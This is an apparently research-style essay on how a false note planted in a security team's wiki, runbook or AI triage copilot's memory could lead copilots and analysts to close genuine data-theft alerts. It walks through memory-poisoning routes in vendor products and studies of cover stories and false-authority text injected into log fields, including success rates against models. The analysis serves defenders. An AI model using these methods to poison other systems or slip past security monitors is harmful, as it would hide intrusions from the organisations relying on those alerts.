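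An intruder couldn't plant the backup note through feedback teaching, which covers only email and collaboration alerts, not alerts about transfers from FS-07. The equivalent there would be a false lesson that a certain sender is a trusted supplier. Microsoft's FAQ on its security agents gives a legitimate example, in which an analyst teaches the agent that emails from a particular domain come from the company's training vendor. The lesson makes an exception for links that lead to malware, which would limit the damage if an intruder took over the vendor's email. A planted lesson probably wouldn't include that exception.

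The same page lists poisoning of the agent's memory, malicious or accidental, as a risk. Microsoft's main protection is that an administrator decides who may give feedback, and can view, edit or delete what the agent has stored.

The agent's permission rules make it easier to add a lesson than to reject one. Teaching the agent requires permissions at least equal to its own, which for email include reading messages and managing alerts. An analyst who handles phishing reports could easily have these. Rejecting a lesson requires the Security Administrator role. The documented steps also let the same person write, preview and save a lesson without a second person's approval. An intruder with one analyst account that has these permissions could therefore add a false lesson, and an analyst who noticed it would need a Security Administrator to reject it.

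Microsoft's two pages differ on how much the analyst sees. The FAQ states that the agent doesn't summarize its interpretation of feedback and that the interface doesn't flag conflicting feedback. The agent's own page describes a preview of the lesson, an error message for conflicts, and a "conflict" status in the feedback list. The agent's page is probably the better guide to the current product, because in copies from mid-2026 it listed email triage as generally available, while the FAQ still called the agents a public preview and used the phishing agent's old name.

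Even so, a conflict check compares feedback only with earlier feedback, so it can't catch a false lesson about a sender if nobody has taught the agent anything about that sender. Once a false lesson is in place, the check may block a truthful correction until someone rewords the correction or an administrator rejects the false lesson.

The feedback list preserves much of the information that retrieval can lose. Each entry shows the analyst's original comment, the lesson made from it, and who submitted the feedback and when. This helps a person who reviews the list, but Microsoft doesn't specify whether the model also receives the name and date when it applies the lesson.

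Administrators can also give Defender's copilot local notes by uploading their organization's response guidelines, which shape its advice on how to classify and respond to an incident, according to Microsoft's overview of the product. If an uploaded document contained a false statement about FS-07, the statement could reach the copilot, and the analyst would then receive it as part of a recommendation.

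### Other products

Elastic's internal copilot finds its most important notes by rule ID rather than by searching for similar meaning. When a detection rule fires, software fetches the guide written for that rule and the cases that analysts closed under it in the past 30 days. One agent looks for patterns in those cases, another investigates the alert, and a third writes a summary for the analyst, who makes the final decision.

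The lookup finds earlier cases by rule, regardless of server. If an analyst closed a case about BK-02 with the comment "nightly backup", that comment can come up when the same rule fires for FS-07. The prompt tells the pattern-finding agent to treat analysts' closure reasons and summaries as the truth, and to link to any earlier case with the same activity so an analyst can trace the explanation to its source.

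Elastic gave the pattern-finding agent no tools, partly so that text planted in its input can't override its behavior. That should limit the effect of an instruction hidden in a case comment. But a false closure reason could still mislead the agent without overriding its behavior, because the agent is supposed to use closure reasons.

Datadog's *Bits Security Analyst* recommends a verdict on each alert and takes two kinds of local notes. A general file applies to every investigation, and separate entries cover particular situations. Staff can switch an entry off or set a date after which the agent stops using it. A legitimate note about a temporary data migration could therefore expire when the migration ends. The date is optional, though, so an intruder who could create an entry could leave the date out.

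Datadog's agent for diagnosing technical faults, a separate product, forms memories much more freely than Microsoft's triage agent does. Datadog says that all positive feedback creates a memory, and that negative feedback does too if the user adds details in the chat. A user who clicks to approve an answer may not realize that the click also affects future investigations.

The copilot from Panther, another security vendor, reads an organization profile and a runbook field attached to each detection rule. Panther says the copilot can also automatically read the comments on an alert during triage, so a comment meant only for colleagues can act as a triage note.

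Google documents a much narrower set of inputs for its triage agent. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* lists log searches, threat intelligence, and case details such as tags and priority, but no wiki or runbook. Analysts give feedback with a thumbs up or down, so they can't use it to add a note about backups. A planted wiki page has no documented way to reach this agent, which probably can't benefit from honest pages either.

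However, customers can also build their own way for a model to read their notes. *Modular Security Expertise* (mluwork and Dye, 2026) describes set-ups for Google's security platform in which general-purpose models read a SOC's runbooks from a folder of text files. The vendor's name therefore isn't enough to predict whether a copilot will see a planted note. The runbook files can include structured details at the top, where a team could record an author and a review date.

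### What determines q for a copilot

For a copilot, q, the chance that the reader sees the note, is roughly a product:

q = s × m

Here s is the chance that the note gets into a source the copilot reads, and m is the chance that the lookup for a given alert then puts it in the model's input. The weight the model gives the note is part of b.

Access limits and approval steps lower s. In Elastic's older assistant, a private entry affected only the user who made it, and changing a shared entry required a separate privilege. Microsoft's agent uses feedback only if someone has chosen to turn it into a lesson. Having a second person check each new note against the backup schedule would lower s further, but checking only the wording would do little.

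Automatic lookup raises m, which is close to 1 for a note in a guide that software fetches every time the rule fires, or in a general file that applies to every investigation. Elastic's older assistant also added any entry marked "required knowledge" to every message without a search. If the software searches by meaning instead, m depends on how well the note matches the alert and how many other passages compete with it. m is lower still if a person has to ask. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of SOC practitioners, one participant praised a knowledge database that junior analysts query through a language model. A planted note in such a database would reach an analyst only if they asked a question that retrieved it.

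As an example with invented numbers, suppose the company's wiki has no approval step and the copilot indexes all of it, so s is 1. If the search returns the FS-07 note for 70 percent of the relevant alerts, q is 0.7. If the company adds a reviewer who catches four out of five false notes, s falls to 0.2 and q to 0.14. The 0.14 is an average over many planted notes, since q is zero for a note the reviewer rejects and still 0.7 for one the reviewer misses.

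The worked example earlier gave the copilot a q of 0.95, which is plausible for a note in a rule's guide but probably too high for one page in a large wiki. For an alert about FS-07, q is zero if the note has to reach Microsoft's agent through its lessons, because they don't cover such alerts. It is also zero for a wiki page that Google's agent can't read. The human figure is also uncertain, but the interns in the Dutch field study consulted a wiki in at most 14 percent of their investigations. A copilot with automatic access to the wiki could easily exceed that.

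A copilot's q probably also varies less from night to night than an analyst's. Nearly identical alerts about FS-07 produce nearly identical searches, so a note that comes up on the first night will probably come up on the tenth. A note that ranks just below the cutoff may stay out of the model's input every time.

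## Whether copilots doubt a note more or less than analysts do

A reader who sees the planted note may not act on it. In the formula for expected wrongful closures, b measures how much the note sways the reader, so b should be lower for a more skeptical reader.

Source skepticism means noticing who wrote a note, checking its claim against evidence the writer doesn't control, and giving the note less weight when the author or the claim looks wrong. Each of these steps can fail separately. For example, an analyst might notice that a page has no named author and believe it anyway, or a copilot might find no backup job for FS-07 and still close the alert.

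A copilot that ignored all notes would have a b of zero, but it would also escalate BK-02's backup every night. To be useful, a skeptical copilot has to distinguish the note about FS-07 from the one about BK-02.

### Noticing who wrote the note

An analyst can open the page's edit history, or remember that the named author left last year. The Dutch field study suggests that analysts seldom do such things unprompted. A copilot gets the author's name and the date only if the software sends them with the text, and these details matter only if they change the model's answer.

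Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that source labels change models' answers, though not in a way that would stop this intruder. They asked 13 open-weight models multiple-choice questions about fictional people, buildings and organizations. Each question came with two tables that disagreed on one detail, and they measured how far the model's answer shifted when they attributed the tables to different sources. All 13 models favored a table with a named source over one without. Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users.

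A model that favors official sources will favor a planted note for the same reason that it favors an honest one. Both are in the company's own runbook, and the planted note may be under a real colleague's name. The author's name helps identify a planted note only if the name is missing or odd, for example if a note about a file server comes from an account in the sales department.

Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating information from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference. A false claim about FS-07 could easily be repeated. It might start on a wiki page, reappear in the case comment of an analyst who believed it, and end up in a lesson, so the copilot receives it three times from what look like three sources. People also fall for repeated rumors, but an analyst can ask each colleague where they heard the claim.

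When the researchers let models answer that the question couldn't be settled, the equivalent of escalating in triage, most models still picked one of the two tables more than half the time. But these were trivia questions with nothing at stake, and the models are older than those in current copilots, so the results may not carry over to a copilot prompted to be careful about attacks.

### Checking the note against other evidence

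An analyst can check the note about FS-07 by looking at the job schedule or messaging the server's owner. A copilot can check only what its tools can reach, and it usually can't message anyone, but it can make the same check on every alert without getting tired.

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, tested how much depends on having such evidence available. Their AI agents looked for weaknesses in practice targets and in published software vulnerabilities, rather than triaging alerts. The agents could search a collection of 8,651 write-ups, to which the researchers added false ones. Each of these made a plausible false claim and gave the model no instructions, so it worked like a cover story. Some of the claims led agents to conclude that a real weakness wasn't there, which is about as close to a wrongful closure as this task allows.

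Whether an agent adopted a false claim depended largely on what evidence it could use to refute the claim. Agents tended to reject claims that the target's own code contradicted. When only general knowledge could refute a claim, results varied by model, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that Opus 4 had adopted. Both versions adopted claims about things they couldn't inspect, such as the behavior of an outside component. In model-comparison runs with no correct write-up available, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro adopted the false claim in all nine of their challenges, and Claude did in all five of its challenges.

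On one of those challenges, all three models adopted the false claim in the comparison. In a full run with tools, the agent retrieved the false write-up but rejected it after coming across code that contradicted it.

Whether FS-07 has a backup job is a fact about one company's file server, so a newer model can't settle it with general knowledge, even if it has more. A copilot that can query the job scheduler can refute the claim in seconds. Without that access, it can't check the claim, and the results of Park and colleagues suggest that even a strong model would probably accept it. A SOC worried about planted notes may therefore gain more from connecting its copilot to the scheduler than from buying a better model.

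*TriFleetRCA*, a paper on diagnosing faults in server clusters, reports a more reassuring result for an internal runbook. The researchers added a false runbook containing an instruction to recommend a destructive action, and turned off the filter that would have removed it. The runbook entered the model's input in all 20 analyses, but the model, a small one from the Qwen2.5 family, never followed it. The note about FS-07 differs from that runbook because it gives an innocent explanation that fits the logs, whereas the runbook contained an order and the other evidence supported a different conclusion. The filter might not catch the note either, because it checks for wording typical of instructions, and a plain statement about a backup has none.

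A copilot with the right tools may still not use them when it matters. In the alert benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, the five common designs ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, and four of the five retrieved fewer records before dismissing. A careful analyst would check more before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, since a dismissed alert may not be reviewed again.

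### A workflow that forces evidence gathering

If copilots don't reliably look for evidence, the software around them can require it. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a workflow that does this at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They invented an alert that reported only suspicious behavior on a web server, and paired it with two half-hour sets of logs, one from an attack with many failed logins and one from a quiet period.

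Each model judged each set 100 times under two arrangements. In the baseline, it received the alert and a statistical overview of the network logs, then gave a verdict. In the workflow, the model first had to plan an investigation by choosing up to four ready-made searches, always including a keyword search of the text logs. Software ran the searches, a second call to the model summarized the results, and a third returned either the verdict or a request for one more round.

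The figures below are for the attack logs, in percent of runs.

| Model | Baseline: malicious / benign / uncertain | Workflow: malicious / benign / uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 1 / 99 | 94 / 0 / 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 81 / 4 / 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 35 / 65 | 95 / 3 / 2 |

The share of correct verdicts rose from zero to about 93 percent on average. The zero is less alarming than it sounds, though news coverage such as Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* emphasized it. Two of the four baseline models almost always answered "uncertain", according to counts by Eilertsen and colleagues, who nonetheless write that the baseline models classified the attack as benign. A SOC would presumably send the uncertain alerts to a person. Only Gemma, which classified everything as benign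 in the baseline, would have closed the attack every time.

The workflow had a drawback on the quiet logs. GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs, so it would have passed every harmless alert of this kind to an analyst. The other three models correctly answered "benign" in 52 to 89 percent of runs.

Eilertsen and colleagues included no planted note in their experiment and leave deliberate manipulation to future work. A workflow like theirs would probably help against a note that dismisses a noisy attack. One of their outputs cites 286 failed logins on a single account, and that figure in a model's input would be strong evidence against a note calling the activity routine.

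It would help much less with FS-07. The ready-made searches cover things like which machines set off the most alerts and which web pages they requested. For the nightly theft, similar searches would return a large transfer at two in the morning, as the note describes. The model would have gathered evidence as the workflow requires, and that evidence would seem to confirm the note. The workflow needs a step that tests the note by looking up whatever it relies on, which here is the backup job.

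The model that gives the verdict receives only the summary. If the summary includes the claim that FS-07 runs a backup but omits its source, the model can't take that source into account.

### Giving a doubtful source less weight

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that language models often spot a problem with a source and go along with the source anyway. They showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source supported its estimate with a description of its method and some statistics. In some versions the statistics were impossible, for instance a margin of error far too narrow for the number of people surveyed.

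When shown only that source and asked for a statistical review, all six models nearly always identified the impossible margin of error, though they missed some subtler errors in other subject areas. But in the four-way chat, they mostly went along with the fabrication. Adding impossible statistics to a sound method increased the source's influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid ones did.

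For the customer figures, the three Claude models' written reasoning included doubts about the impossible statistic only 15 to 29 percent of the time. When it did, it still endorsed the source 48 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the model. In one example, the reasoning described the figure as suspicious and then gave the source significant weight.

Triage notes rarely contain statistics, so the experiment is only indirectly relevant. But a copilot with a note, an alert and a page of search results is also combining several sources, and that is when the models in the experiment stopped applying a skill they had. A model that would flag problems in the FS-07 note if asked about it directly may not flag them during triage.

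Telling the models to be careful didn't fix this. A general request to evaluate all sources critically had almost no effect. A checklist naming the exact statistical errors made some models trust the fabricated figures less, but it usually reduced their trust in valid figures too. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket skepticism, and in a SOC it would mean escalating BK-02's backups along with the thefts from FS-07. Their table is a little more encouraging, because it shows that the checklist helped Claude Opus 4.5 distinguish between the two kinds of figures, though imperfectly. On a scale where 1 means following the source completely, the checklist lowered the model's reliance on impossible figures by 0.39 and on valid ones by 0.18.

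A separate reviewer seems to work better than a warning in the prompt. In the more accurate design by Tsegai and colleagues, the agent that challenges a verdict doesn't share the reasoning behind it. The agent that judges between the two sides corrected 31 wrong verdicts and reversed no right ones. But none of the alerts included a planted note, and all of these agents would be equally misled if the same false note were the best evidence they had.

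People aren't clearly better at this. Pradhan and Goley cite earlier experiments in which meaningless equations made research look better to non-experts and irrelevant brain science made bad explanations more convincing. They also report that people, unlike the models, stop being impressed once they recognize that a figure is impossibly precise. The hospital study is the nearest evidence on analysts, but its triage entries were true, so it doesn't show what an expert does after noticing that something is wrong with a note.

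### Cover stories in log fields

Experiments so far have tested parts of skepticism separately, mostly outside a SOC. In the experiments closest to the planted-note case, a triage model receives realistic alerts with attacker-written text among the evidence.

The largest is by Canale, who simulated a company modeled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The company had 200 people, 343 devices and 35 kinds of logs, and produced about 415,000 log events a day. Canale injected attacks of 26 types along with harmless activity that resembled them, such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during real incidents. Detection software combined weak signals into alerts, and a model decided which alerts an analyst should see. For each alert, the model received up to 25 events and local context such as a person's role, usual hours and on-call status.

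Canale tested two Google models, the cheap Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the stronger Gemini 4. Both cut false alarms by about 90 percent, from 32.7 a day to about 3. But of the 39 attack cases that the detection software had found, flash-lite left 17 (44 percent) with no open alert in the analysts' queue, and Gemini 4 left 12 (31 percent). In this run, a tenth of the fields an attacker could write to contained inserted text, but no attacker was adapting that text to the model's verdicts.

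In these errors, the models often cited the right events but classified them as harmless. No answer cited an event that wasn't in the model's input, and on real attacks more than half of the cited events belonged to the attack. Removing local context lowered the share of all attacks that still had an open alert after flash-lite's triage from 30 to 21 percent. Giving flash-lite tools to investigate raised that share to 47 percent, but it also raised false alarms from 2.7 to 18.7 a day.

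Canale ran the same simulated periods with and without injected text to isolate its effect. Even when fixed instructions to the model filled every field an attacker could write to, flash-lite closed only one case because of them and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of them, and the injected text sometimes made it more suspicious.

The next test used an adaptive attacker, a second model that wrote text for those fields. It received only the verdict after each attempt, then tried again. Flash-lite had closed 19 of the 46 suitable cases without the attacker's help. Of the other 27, the attacker got 22 percent closed on the first attempt, 37 percent within four and 56 percent within eight. Gemini 4 had closed 4 of 28 without help. Of the other 24, the attacker got 17 percent closed on the first attempt and no more within four. The cover stories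 that worked usually described the activity as approved maintenance or a routine check.

From these counts, b for a single cover story is roughly 0.13 for flash-lite (6 of all 46 cases) and 0.14 for Gemini 4 (4 of 28). This assumes that a cover story never keeps open a case the model would otherwise have closed, which may be too generous to the attacker. The counts are also too small to show that Gemini 4 is harder to fool on the first attempt, since four successes in 24 are consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 36 percent. They do suggest that repeated attempts help an attacker against the cheaper model.

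However, repeated attempts are risky for the attacker. More than 80 percent of the attempts made the model call the case malicious, so a poor cover story can draw attention to activity that might otherwise have passed. Real intruders also usually can't see the verdict, although a group that reads the SOC's chat messages might.

### False claims of authority

A planted note in a runbook carries authority that a command line doesn't. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested false claims of authority, though again inside log fields. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and synthetic logs that included 120 malicious entries per condition. They inserted one of four kinds of text into each malicious entry: a direct order, a false claim to speak for the security team, an imitation of the system's own formatting, or an order made to look like encoded data.

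Direct orders and fake encoding never got a malicious entry classified as benign. False claims of authority did 68 percent of the time under a bare prompt. When the prompt marked each field and stated that its contents were untrusted data, the rate fell to 15 percent. Adding a keyword filter to that prompt gave 22 percent, which may not be a real difference given the sample size. Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers, instead of adding the filter, gave 33 percent, which is probably a real increase over 15. The restriction applies only after the model has read the false claim, so it can't stop the claim from influencing the verdict.

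Direct orders never succeeded under any prompt, so GPT-4o-mini seems to have recognized nearly all of these attacks when they came without a cover story. If so, p₀ is close to zero, and b for a false claim of authority is close to the full 0.68 or 0.15, depending entirely on how the team wrote the prompt. However, each claim also included an instruction on what to answer, so the effect doesn't come from the cover story alone.

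Summaries were easier to corrupt than verdicts, which matters for advisory copilots. Imitated formatting affected 96 percent of summaries under the bare prompt and 75 percent when the prompt marked fields as untrusted. False authority affected 49 and 44 percent, respectively. The affected summaries mostly left out the attack or played it down, and rarely called the activity benign outright. An analyst who relies on such a summary may therefore see no suspicious claim to question.

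Two posters at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 describe related tests, but their published abstracts give no success rates. Wilson, in *The Weight of Evidence*, built a triage agent and altered one piece of evidence per trial to isolate the effect of a single falsehood. One attacker-controlled field could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning stayed coherent, so a reviewer who checks only whether the explanation makes sense would miss the error. Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*, tested which attacker-written fields survive a real company's log pipeline and still influence the agents that read its output.

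Even less is public about assistants that retrieve a SOC's own documents. Yeduguru's one-line post, *Corpus poisoning and indirect prompt injection against RAG-based SOC assistants*, reports success rates of 80 percent for false documents and 100 percent for hidden instructions. The post doesn't describe the assistant, the number of trials or the criteria for success, so the figures are weak evidence.

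### When the text comes from the team's own notes

Canale put the false text in log fields, as did Pandey and Bhujang, whereas a planted note reaches the copilot as the defenders' own knowledge. There are good reasons to expect this to make the note more persuasive, and some to expect it to make the note less persuasive.

The main reason to expect a higher b is that the best simple defense in these experiments doesn't cover notes. Both studies told the model, in at least some tests, to treat log fields as untrusted data. A team has no obvious reason to give the same instruction about its runbook, which exists for the copilot to rely on. Part of Elastic's internal copilot even has to treat analysts' closure reasons as the truth. If a claim to speak for the security team swayed a model from inside a log field, where no such message belongs, it should be at least as persuasive on the team's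 own page. The source preferences that Schuster and colleagues measured also suggest a higher b.

On the other hand, a note is usually easier to refute than a cover story in a command line, which may concern a one-time repair that left no other record. The note about FS-07 describes a permanent nightly job, which should appear in the scheduler, in the backup system's logs, and on the storage site that receives the copies. The intruder also has to write the note before knowing exactly what the alert will look like, and each revision leaves another entry in the edit history. Canale's attacker, by contrast, could fit each story to a particular event and try again a moment later.

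Where a text appears also affects how analysts judge it. An analyst who sees a justification in a log knows that the person under suspicion may have written it, and few would give it as much weight as a runbook. So moving the falsehood from the log to the wiki probably raises b for both copilots and analysts. But analysts often know which pages nobody has maintained for years and which colleague writes careless notes, an advantage that is hard to give a copilot. To a copilot, a retrieved passage from a neglected page looks much like any other.

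When the copilot can't check the claim, b is probably higher for a planted note than for the same story in a log field. It may be lower for the note when the workflow makes the copilot check. This is an inference from experiments on other kinds of text, since no published test seems to have changed only the location of a false statement.

### No experiment with the same note for both readers

No published experiment also appears to have given analysts and copilots the same false note. The evidence about people comes from real alerts without planted notes and from true notes in hospitals, while the evidence about models comes from false text in logs, chats and public write-ups. Analysts at one SOC misjudged 17 percent of real threats, and Gemini 4's triage erased 31 percent of attacks in a simulation. We can learn little about either reader's skepticism by comparing these figures, because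 the alerts, the information and the unit of counting were different.

A fair test would be practical because Tsegai and colleagues replay their alerts through a working console that people could also use. Analysts and copilots would see the same attack alerts, some with no note and some with a false one, and the difference in closures would give b for each. Adding harmless alerts with honest notes would show whether a skeptical reader can tell honest notes from false ones or just distrusts them all. If both analysts and copilots had access to the job schedule, the researchers could also record who opened it, to distinguish readers who didn't check from those who checked but didn't act on what they found.

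Until someone runs it, the model experiments at least show that either reader could be the more vulnerable one. In the earlier worked example, the copilot's invented b of 0.2 made the note about equally dangerous for both readers. If the other invented values stay the same, the b of 0.14 from Gemini 4 and a single cover story would give the copilot about 0.9 expected wrongful closures, compared with the analyst's 1.35. The b of 0.68 from GPT-4o-mini under a bare prompt would give about 4.5, and the b of 0.15 from the same model with a better prompt would give about 1.0. The analyst's b of 0.5 in that example is not based on any measurement.

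## How many alerts one note can affect

The main reason to expect a planted note to do more harm through a copilot is scale. The argument runs as follows:

1. A copilot consults its stored notes on every matching alert.
2. It reads a given note the same way each time.
3. So one false note leads to many wrongful closures.

Regular lookup raises the expected number of closures, W, because it raises q, the chance that the reader sees the note. Reading the note the same way each time leaves the average unchanged but makes closures cluster, which can matter more.

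### Automatic lookup and word of mouth

A copilot looks up notes automatically, so it reads them far more regularly than an analyst does, but analysts also talk to each other. Someone who reads the note on Monday may mention at shift handover that FS-07 is just the backup, and the others then know what the note says without opening the wiki. Suppose, with invented numbers, that FS-07 sets off one alert a night for ten nights, and that a different analyst handles each one with a 0.3 chance of reading the note. If the analysts never talk, an average of three alerts reach someone who knows what the note says. If the first reader tells everyone, the chance that the analyst on night n knows is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, and the average rises to 7.7 alerts. A copilot with a q of 0.95 would see the note on an average of 9.5 alerts, which is about three times the analysts' average if they never talk and about 1.2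 times if the first reader tells everyone.

Real handovers are less thorough than that. Unlike an automatic lookup, they also give a colleague who knows FS-07 a chance to object that it has no backup job.

At a company that monitors many customers, a note can affect even more alerts if it enters a shared playbook. A note naming FS-07 is useful only on one customer's network, but a general claim about transfers to a certain backup vendor could affect alerts on dozens of networks. A copilot that reads only one company's notes can't spread a false claim that widely.

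### Three alerts and one decision

Suppose an attack raises three alerts, and the reader closes each with probability 0.5. Three analysts might decide independently, but a copilot that reads the note the same way each time in effect makes one decision for all three. The 0.5 is then our uncertainty about whether the note persuades that copilot.

| Alerts closed | Independent decisions | One shared decision |
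|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 50% |
| One | 37.5% | 0% |
| Two | 37.5% | 0% |
| All three | 12.5% | 50% |
| Average number closed | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The average is the same in both cases, so W can't be used to tell them apart. They differ in how often the attack stays hidden. If one surviving alert is enough for an analyst to find the rest, the intruder escapes notice only if all three alerts are closed, which is four times as likely with a shared decision. With ten alerts, independent decisions would close all of them about 0.1 percent of the time, while a shared decision would still do so 50 percent of the time.

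The shared decision also leaves all three alerts open more often, but this doesn't make up for the times it leaves none open. Once a team has one good alert, the second and third together add much less than the first.

However, it is too generous to assume that human analysts make each decision independently. The same analyst may work several nights in a row and close the alert on Thursday because they closed it on Wednesday. If everyone in a SOC has heard about "the backup", the team may behave much like a single reader.

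The number of alerts per attack also matters, and it depends on the detection software. Canale counted dossiers, each containing the alerts about one entity, such as a person or a device, within 24 hours. Software that followed links between entities opened 4.3 dossiers per detected attack, compared with 2.2 for software that combined signals without following links and 1.2 for hand-tuned rules. An attack that raises only one alert has the same chance of staying hidden whether decisions are shared or independent. A copilot's consistency is therefore most harmful where the detection software would have given independent analysts several chances to catch the attack.

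### How consistent a copilot is

Canale repeated one run of the triage stage at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model pick the most likely next word each time. The verdicts were identical on all 169 alerts.

Canale doesn't name the model behind that result. Canale also found that Gemini 4 was not fully deterministic at the same setting. In one case, it kept an attack's only alert open on the first scoring and closed it on the second, with no attacker text present either time. In a separate test that compared cases with and without inserted text, background variation flipped about 10 percent of verdicts.

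Even a small chance of escalating an alert despite the note helps catch a long theft. If a copilot misled by the note still escalates each alert independently with probability 0.1, it has a 65 percent chance of escalating at least one of ten nightly alerts. With three alerts, the chance is 27 percent.

A repeated run measures whether a model gives the same answer to the same alert, but the scale argument depends on the model giving the same answer to different alerts that share a note. For FS-07 the difference is small, since one night's transfer looks much like the next. The difference matters when an attack sets off alerts for a strange login, an unknown program and a large transfer, because the note explains only the transfer.

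### Whether a second AI reviewer helps

A SOC might try to reduce its reliance on one model's decision by having a second model review every closure. If the note misleads each model half the time and their errors are independent, it will mislead both 25 percent of the time.

Language models' errors are correlated, even across companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common.

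Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was around 20 percent. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere. But the arithmetic is the same as for the three alerts, except that every firm rejects an applicant instead of every alert being closed.

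The pattern holds for much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better, on 400 pairs. The judges were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 identical errors. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The researchers convert this into an effective number of judges:

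effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Three judges with a correlation ρ of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, the two reviewers of the FS-07 alert would both accept the note as true 39 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if they were independent and 50 percent for a single model. Adding the second reviewer would therefore bring less than half the improvement that independence would.

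Larger panels don't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Rewording the prompt or changing the temperature made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors slightly more alike.

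People in the same study were more independent than the models, but not fully independent. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes. The gap looks wider in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. SOC analysts who share a room and a wiki are probably less independent than annotators or forecasters.

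These studies measure mistakes that models make on their own. Two reviewers of the FS-07 alert would also share the false note, which could make them even more likely to make the same error. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, notes that when several agents inherit one bad search result, a large majority may reflect a single mistake.

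*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with questions about company filings. When the researchers corrupted one figure in the evidence given to the model, accuracy fell from 50 percent to zero, but agreement among the model's repeated answers barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.59. A check against the same corrupted evidence caught 35 percent of the errors, while a check against the original passage caught 77 percent. For a reasoning model, the figures were 68 and 90 percent. The models were small, and the researchers designed the test to show the most that independent checking could achieve. With a planted note, a second model that can open the backup schedule would probably also catch more errors than one that receives only the note and the logs, because it can check against the original evidence.

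The kind of falsehood also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged explicit tool errors in 91 percent of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59 percent. A false note about a nightly backup is much more like a plausible wrong value.

Some evidence also favors a second model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a different company's model found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two separate reviews by the original model found 42.7 percent. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's strongest model, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than from using different models. A careful reader could also spot many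 of the planted errors in the material itself, such as contradictions within a document, but the FS-07 note contains no such clue.

Mixing strong and weak models seems to add independence. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. A SOC that mixes models this way could therefore get somewhat worse verdicts even though its reviewers are more independent.

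Extra reviewers may still help by creating doubt. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents that pool evidence, agents with no first-hand evidence weakened a false consensus but left the group uncertain rather than correct. Uncertainty is useful in triage because a doubtful alert can go to a person, though BK-02's backup might also go to a person.

### Verdicts that close alerts

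The scale argument also assumes that the copilot's verdict takes effect. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 892 posts from Reddit security forums, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Most posters who described using language models for security work used them for support and made the decisions themselves. Only five posts described a model handling some class of task fully autonomously. The posters' jobs are unverified. The posts are also more than a year old, and autonomy may well be more common now that products such as Microsoft's triage agent resolve alerts by themselves.

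Some teams in the study already divided alerts between models and people. One poster's team let a model assess noisy, high-volume, low-impact alerts, and people looked only at the outliers. Nightly backup alerts fit that description. So a team can keep people in charge of every serious alert and still let the model close the kind that a planted note is most likely to cover.

A fixed rule about which alerts the model may close can also limit how many alerts the note affects. In Canale's most guarded pipeline, the detection software found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict because at least one of their alerts was severe or high-risk. A false note read by the model could have hidden at most the other 25. Whether such a rule would help with FS-07 depends on how much risk the software assigns to a large transfer at night.

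### Narrow notes and broad notes

The planted note about FS-07 covers one server and one kind of alert. It may match ten alerts in ten nights, but the intruder probably did other things first, such as logging in with a stolen password or running an unfamiliar program. The software might also retrieve the note for alerts about those actions, since they mention the same server, but the backup job described in the note doesn't explain a login from an unknown laptop.

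Canale's results show how much those other alerts can matter. An automated attacker wrote one cover story for each of seven attacks on the most guarded pipeline and put it in every log field it controlled. After four rounds of feedback, it had hidden none of the attacks. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but each attack had another alert that the attacker couldn't write to. Seven attacks are too few for a reliable rate. A note can also affect alerts whose log fields the intruder can't touch, but it must contain a believable explanation for each kind of alert it covers.

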